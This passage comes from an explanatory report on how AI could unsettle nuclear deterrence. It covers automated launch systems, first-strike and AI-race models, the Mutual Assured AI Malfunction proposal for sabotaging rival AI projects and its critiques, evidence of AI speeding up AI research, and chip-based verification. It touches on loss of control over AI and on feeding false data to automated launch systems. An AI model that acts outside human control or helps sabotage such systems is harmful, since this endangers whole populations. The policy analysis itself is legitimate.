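A government that doubts its orders will get through can authorize others to launch nuclear weapons. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in some circumstances. Delegation makes killing the leaders less useful to an attacker, but it increases the risk that an officer will launch by mistake or without good reason.

Launching faster is the most effective answer to a first strike. If all 100 launchers in the example fired before the attacker's warheads landed, the interceptors would face 100 warheads instead of five, and 20 would get through. The danger is launching on a false alarm. Suppose a warning system mistakenly reports an attack once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would be about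 99 percent likely to be false.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) states that the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not report it as an attack. AI might reduce such errors by comparing more sources of data. But there are almost no real nuclear attacks to train it on, and an officer used to the system being right might be less willing to overrule it.

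The third response is to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union partly did this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch, so a person still made the final decision. The system may still be active in some form.

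Full automation would remove that decision too. It would address the doubt in the bargaining models about whether leaders would retaliate once retaliation had become suicidal. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear policy, have called for the United States to build its own Dead Hand. Few others agree. Even Peters (2026), at the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of less human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Hackers could also target an automated system and make it fire by feeding it false data.

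### Experiments on automated threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

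The first experiment included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two omitted it, making the difference between the versions less stark. Members of the public read only one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
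| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it increase fear of an accidental launch? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation.

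The findings are some evidence that automation can help a government make threats, but the effect is inconsistent. Participants were also told that the system was on, which removed an important doubt. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that the system was on, and NATO might suspect that Putin had kept a way to switch it off.

The experiments also concern an aggressor that uses automation to keep others out of a war, rather than a victim that uses it to guarantee retaliation. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a Dead Hand would deter a first strike. They suggest another danger, that a rising power could attack a neighbour and use an automated threat to deter others from intervening.

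### How far AI has entered nuclear command

In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in nuclear command offered both opportunities and risks. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. Work on nuclear systems continued in areas such as cybersecurity.

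Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress on keeping people in control. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, but Russia has made no such pledge. The agreement has no means of verification, and it covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it.

Daryl Kimball's account in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is more alarming. He writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp are more specific about what the Pentagon is doing and are probably the better guide to American priorities. Kimball's main worry would hold even if they are right, because AI that analyses intelligence for conventional forces can still shape what a president believes during a nuclear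 crisis. Even if a person makes the final decision, they may have only a few minutes and an AI summary to base it on.

The pressure to automate will depend on how secure each country's forces are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that AI's effects on nuclear stability in general will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A government confident that its submarines will survive can wait to see whether an alarm is real. One that fears losing its launchers, its missiles in flight and its communications within the same half hour has much more reason to delegate, launch early or hand the decision to a machine. An attempt by the dominant power to escape retaliation could therefore increase both the temptation to start a war and the risk of an accidental one.

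## Forecasts of power shifts if retaliation were no longer assured

Great powers have lived without assured retaliation before. A determined attacker might have destroyed the Soviet Union's nuclear force in the 1950s, or China's over several decades, yet nobody tried. In both cases, though, the weaker side was moving towards a secure force, one that could survive a first strike. As far as anyone knows, no great power has had a secure force and then lost it, but AI might cause that to happen.

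Forecasts of what would follow therefore rest on models, analogies, war games and personal estimates. A model can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and an estimate shows what an informed person believes, but neither has a track record that anyone can check. Even if the great powers are still at peace in 2040, it would be hard to tell whether deterrence had survived a threat from AI or had never faced one.

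War could come about in three ways:

1. The frontrunner, meaning the state ahead in AI, gains a first strike that it trusts and then attacks its rival or coerces it.
2. The lagging state expects to lose its deterrent and acts while it still has one.
3. Both sides adopt faster launch procedures out of fear and stumble into a war that neither wanted.

### A first strike that the frontrunner trusts

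Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for when a first strike pays. The value of winning has to be greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/p, where:

- p is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it.
- D is the harm that retaliation would do. Retaliation comes only if the strike fails, so (1 − p)D is the harm the attacker should expect on average.
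- I is the cost of mounting the attack, which the attacker pays whether or not the strike works.
- Dividing by p raises the threshold, because the attacker wins the prize only if the strike succeeds.

The table sets D at 50, as in the earlier bargaining example, and I at 1.

| Chance that the strike works | What victory must be worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52 |
| 85% | 10 |
| 99% | 1.5 |

The whole prize in that example was worth 10, so by this formula an attack is worthwhile if it has more than an 85 percent chance of working. The threshold was 92 percent in the bargaining example, because there the attacker might still lose the war and peace was worth something to it. If retaliation did twice as much harm, victory would have to be worth about 19 to justify an attack with an 85 percent chance of working.

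Tan's formula gives waiting a value of zero, which is reasonable while both sides have secure forces. If the frontrunner instead expects to lose its advantage, and that loss has a value of −3 units, the value victory must have to justify an attack with an 85 percent chance of success falls from 10 to about 6.5. A temporary lead is therefore more dangerous than a lasting one, because a frontrunner that expects to stay ahead has little reason for preventive war.

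Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that no advantage in new technology lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find something better. He also thinks that AI, together with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can now track targets that used to survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. His main illustration is the phone app that American car insurers use to track their customers' driving. The comparison is weak, because those customers install the app to get a discount, whereas a missile crew can leave its phones at home. But if he is right about both tracking and short-lived advantages, chances to strike first could open and close repeatedly. Bracken expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous whatever policies governments choose, partly because international power is shifting at the same time.

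Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably hold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they argued that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. The defender has the easier task, because it can often respond with simple measures such as netting over roads, while the attacker has to succeed everywhere at once. Even cutting every line of command might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines, for example, carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he judges that an attack has destroyed the country.

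Lalwani also asked how a president would react if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not risk American cities by acting on it. Winter-Levy added that armed forces take much longer to test and adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it. Both accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. Their case is strongest if rivals have years to respond.

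A frontrunner that could disarm its rival with a first strike might not need to launch one. A rival that knew it was defenceless would probably give way, since it would lose more by fighting. War would then require the two sides to disagree about whether the strike would work, which they might well do because neither could test it. The frontrunner could not easily prove that the strike would work either, because showing that it knew where the rival's submarines were would prompt the rival to hide them better.

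### What a frontrunner could do without a first strike

AI could also shift power while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) follow OpenAI in defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the winner of the race to build AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute or annex territory, and other states would take great risks to prevent that.

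Goldstein and Salib expect more proxy wars if deterrence survives. Nuclear threats are not credible over distant stakes, so the side with better conventional forces usually wins such wars, and a state with AGI might start them freely. They think that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory but probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. These conflicts would resemble the series of limited wars that Gilpin feared.

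Winter-Levy is more doubtful that an economic or technical lead brings political control. He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea. Neither lead has let Washington dictate to those governments on the matters they care about most. These are good examples of the limits of coercing a nuclear-armed state at home, but weaker evidence of whether such a state can protect its interests abroad.

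### Acting before the deterrent fails

In Fearon's model, the dominant power attacks because it expects to decline. But if the United States led in AI, China could have the most to fear from the future, even while its economy was catching up. The commitment problem would then be reversed, because the United States could not commit to leaving China alone once China was unable to retaliate.

But a lagging state that started a nuclear war would still face the frontrunner's retaliation. In the bargaining example, losing the entire prize without a fight would be only a fifth as bad for it as retaliation. The lagging state also cannot be sure that its deterrent will fail. If it puts the chance of failure at 50 percent, an all-out attack makes sense only if subjection would be twice as bad as nuclear retaliation and the attack would reliably prevent subjection.

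Some governments might see subjection that way. Rulers who expected to lose power and perhaps their lives could value the future differently from their citizens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Winter-Levy argues, by contrast, that governments know what a nuclear war would be like but can only guess at life under a rival with superior AI. That uncertainty should make most of them reluctant to choose war.

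Sabotage is much less risky. Suppose the lagging state sees a 50 percent chance of subjection and could halve that chance by damaging the frontrunner's data centres. If it counts subjection as a loss of 10, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the risk of nuclear escalation is below about 5 percent. If it considers subjection as bad as nuclear retaliation, it would accept a risk of up to about a third. The lagging state's own arsenal also gives it some protection from reprisals, so it has a reason to act before that arsenal becomes vulnerable.

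### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is both a prediction about how states will behave and a recommendation that they organise this behaviour. It works roughly as follows:

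1. Each great power spies on the others' AI projects.
2. If one of them starts a project that could give it overwhelming power, the others sabotage it. The main example is a large fleet of AI systems that develops the next generation of AI without human researchers.
3. The saboteurs begin with covert interference. If that fails, they move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.
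4. Each state expects this response and therefore holds back, or agrees to inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such projects are easy targets. The most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers could not easily move them underground. Security at most AI companies is weak, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They also stress that sabotage differs from mutual assured destruction, which threatens punishment after an attack. Sabotage would stop a dangerous project before it finished, so it would work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. They call this preemption, though the usual term is preventive action.

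This kind of deterrence would work only if AI projects, unlike nuclear arsenals, stayed easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

### Why critics doubt that sabotage would keep the peace

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the prediction into three claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and gives each claim a probability, conditional on the ones before it:

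| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks American AI projects and the United States does not back down. That outcome is the closest to a great-power war, though the United States might repair the damage and carry on. The numbers are Delaney's own judgement, so they are useful mainly for showing which claims the argument most depends on.

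He doubts the second claim partly because China would have to fear the American response to most of the attacks it could make. These range from hacking to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. China might also hope to catch up by copying American models. And because AI improves gradually, a frontrunner could enlarge its projects a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment or a clear reason to attack.

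Delaney had made some of these points earlier with Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The paper argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on the way and easy to trace to its source, while progress in AI is none of these. It adds that threats of retaliation could deter the saboteur. In 2018, for example, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

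The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI, doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress on both sides without stopping it. A few war games are thin evidence, but they suggest that sabotage might become a lasting part of the rivalry without leading to war or restraint.

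Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. If sabotage would leave the state no worse off than stopping, the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its hostile intentions. They also think vague limits can deter, as the American threat over cyberattacks apparently has. Fully automated AI research, they argue, would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals enough time to react.

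The reply is convincing on vague limits but less so on escalation. If early sabotage only delays the project, the saboteur has to choose between accepting defeat and attacking something more valuable. By then it may have less time and a weaker deterrent. MIRI proposes setting limits much earlier, on advanced chip factories or on the amount of computing power in one place, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. That would leave more time before anyone felt forced to act, but states would also have to give up much more of the benefit of AI.

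### Faster launch and accidental war

A state that feared a disarming strike could respond without attacking anyone. Winter-Levy expects such states to disperse launchers, drive them faster, cut radio signals that might reveal them and let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each measure makes a disarming strike harder but an accident more likely. Goldstein and Salib mention automated retaliation. They also mention a more extreme option that missile defence could not stop, in which a weak state threatens to blow up a hidden stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory, hoping the climatic effects would harm everyone.

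Small changes in annual risk add up over time. If such measures raised the chance of accidental nuclear war from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the chance over 20 years would rise from about 2 to 18 percent. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones. Such a war would require only fear on one side and a mistake on either, so it could happen even if neither side had ambitions or achieved a breakthrough.

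An accidental war would only partly fit the older theories linking power shifts to war. In Organski's and Gilpin's theories, states fight over who will lead. In an accidental war, a shift in power would lead states to put their forces on a dangerous footing, and a faulty sensor could then start the fighting. Some of the responses that strengthen deterrence in Winter-Levy and Lalwani's account also make such an accident more likely, so war could still break out even if they are right that deterrence will survive.

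### Why fear of disaster may not slow the race

Tan's main argument is that governments may not slow AI development together, even if they know the risks. In his model, two states race to deploy AGI. This time p is the chance that the AI stays under control, and D is the harm to everyone if it does not. If the AI stays under control, the state that deploys first gets the prize and the other gets little or nothing. Both states suffer the full harm if control is lost.

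Suppose the state that deploys first spends 1 on deployment and has a 50 percent chance of keeping control, which wins it a prize worth 10. If it loses control, the disaster leaves each state 50 worse off. The state that deploys first can expect 5 − 25 − 1 = −21, and the state that lets its rival go first can expect −25. Going first is better by 4, although both states would be far better off if neither deployed. If the disaster left each state 100 worse off, the figures would be −46 and −50. The difference would still be 4, because both states suffer the disaster whichever of them deploys.

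Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which states deploy despite an expected loss. With these numbers, it covers prizes worth between 2 and 52. A larger disaster widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment without changing the prize that triggers the race. But in a nuclear standoff, a state that waits stays safe, so a larger disaster makes a first strike less attractive.

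The race gets worse when a state believes it is more competent than its rival. If it thinks it has a 60 percent chance of controlling the AI and its rival only 50 percent, going first appears to reduce the expected disaster by 5 units. The more a government fears the disaster, then, the more eager it is to go first.

The result assumes that the rival will deploy even if the state waits. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the comparison would be between −21 and zero, and neither state would deploy. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states can choose restraint before a race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. The result also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser kept 40 percent of the prize, both choices in the example would be worth −23 and the reason to hurry would disappear.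 A nuclear force that survived the arrival of AGI could let the loser keep such a share. Assured retaliation might therefore reduce the pressure to hurry in the AI race as well as deter attack, and losing it would increase that pressure.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even the likely winner should not race. They start from a game in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because racing raises the risks of preventive war, nuclear instability and loss of control over AI. With that change alone, each state still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0 if its rival races and 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back.

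The rest of their case is stronger. They argue that a state's own behaviour affects whether its rival races, which undermines Tan's first assumption. They also doubt that winning would bring domination. To dominate, a state might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could prevent so large a gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. These obstacles make racing less attractive, but the leaders of either country may still race if they are convinced that winning would bring domination.

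### What a rival can see

A lagging state would act on what it believed about the frontrunner's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the "mere impression" that a rival could find a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence, and the bargaining example supports this. The frontrunner has to be around 85 to 92 percent confident that its technology works before it would attack first. But a lagging state that sees only a 10 percent chance of subjection, and could halve that chance by sabotaging the technology, has reason to sabotage it if the risk of nuclear escalation is below about 1 percent. It could also put its forces on higher alert. So even a breakthrough that never works, and never tempts the frontrunner to attack, could lead to sabotage and accidents.

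Belief alone is much less likely to lead the lagging state to launch an all-out nuclear attack, because the frontrunner would retaliate whether or not its new technology was real.

Recent evidence on AI progress gives rivals some reason for concern. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the twofold estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

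METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. This makes the speed-up harder for foreign governments to detect, because satellite images can show new data centres but not better research methods. Even people with unusual access found the evidence hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder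 to measure.

None of this shows that AI is close to exposing anyone's submarines. Faster progress on well-defined tasks does not shorten the time needed to build satellites or integrate new weapons into an armed force. But it leaves somewhat less certainty about the most reassuring scenario, in which rivals watch a threat develop slowly and adapt. According to Winter-Levy, the advance other states are least likely to notice is better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects. New interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean would be far more visible.

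Computing power is easier to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries and does not measure the quality of their models, but it suggests why China might fear that a small lag could grow. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power could hold China back even if it had the same models, because it could run fewer copies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that automated research could turn a lead of months into a very large gap in ability. If progress depends more on ideas that rivals can copy, the gap should stay small, leaving less reason to act.

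### Ways to reassure a rival

The United States and China have begun to talk about these dangers. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that they announced a dialogue in September and a channel for AI incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that at the November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The incident channel could help prevent an accidental war, since an early call might explain a false alarm, but it does not assure China that a stronger United States would leave it alone.

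A promise not to exploit a future advantage is subject to the commitment problem. Delaney considers an unusual solution, in which the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint, and Beijing would also need a way to verify that the AI had the rule.

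*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building such checks into AI chips. Each chip would have a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. States could use these processors to verify limits on training powerful models. The paper also lists guarantees about the balance of power and national sovereignty as possible uses.

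Making a chip that both sides trust is difficult. The rivals could design it together and justify every choice, so that neither can hide a weakness in it. Or they could fit it with two processors, one made by each side, and have it lock itself if their outputs differ. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, testing one in every 1,000 chips made would give inspectors about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Aarne and Petrie would add other checks, including a register of chips and data centres and continued spying by national intelligence agencies. States would also have to account for existing powerful chips that lack the mechanism.

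Such a system could not bind a frontrunner forever, since a government that controlled the data centres could eventually throw out the inspectors or replace the chips. But doing so would warn its rivals and give them time to respond. Tan is more cautious about verification, which he thinks would slow the race during development but could destabilise the final stage, when one side might break out of the agreement. He would combine it with a commitment to share the benefits, because a state that expects a reasonable outcome after losing the race has less reason to sabotage the winner.

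Limits on chips would also leave part of the nuclear problem untouched, because a frontrunner could comply fully and still use permitted AI to analyse satellite images of mobile launchers. To reassure a rival that its arsenal would survive, the frontrunner would have to accept limits on the sensors, interceptors and accurate warheads that a disarming strike requires. The superpowers have at least counted interceptors and warheads before. Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest some steps that need no agreement, such as searching nuclear command systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit and avoiding public talk of a race for a wonder weapon.
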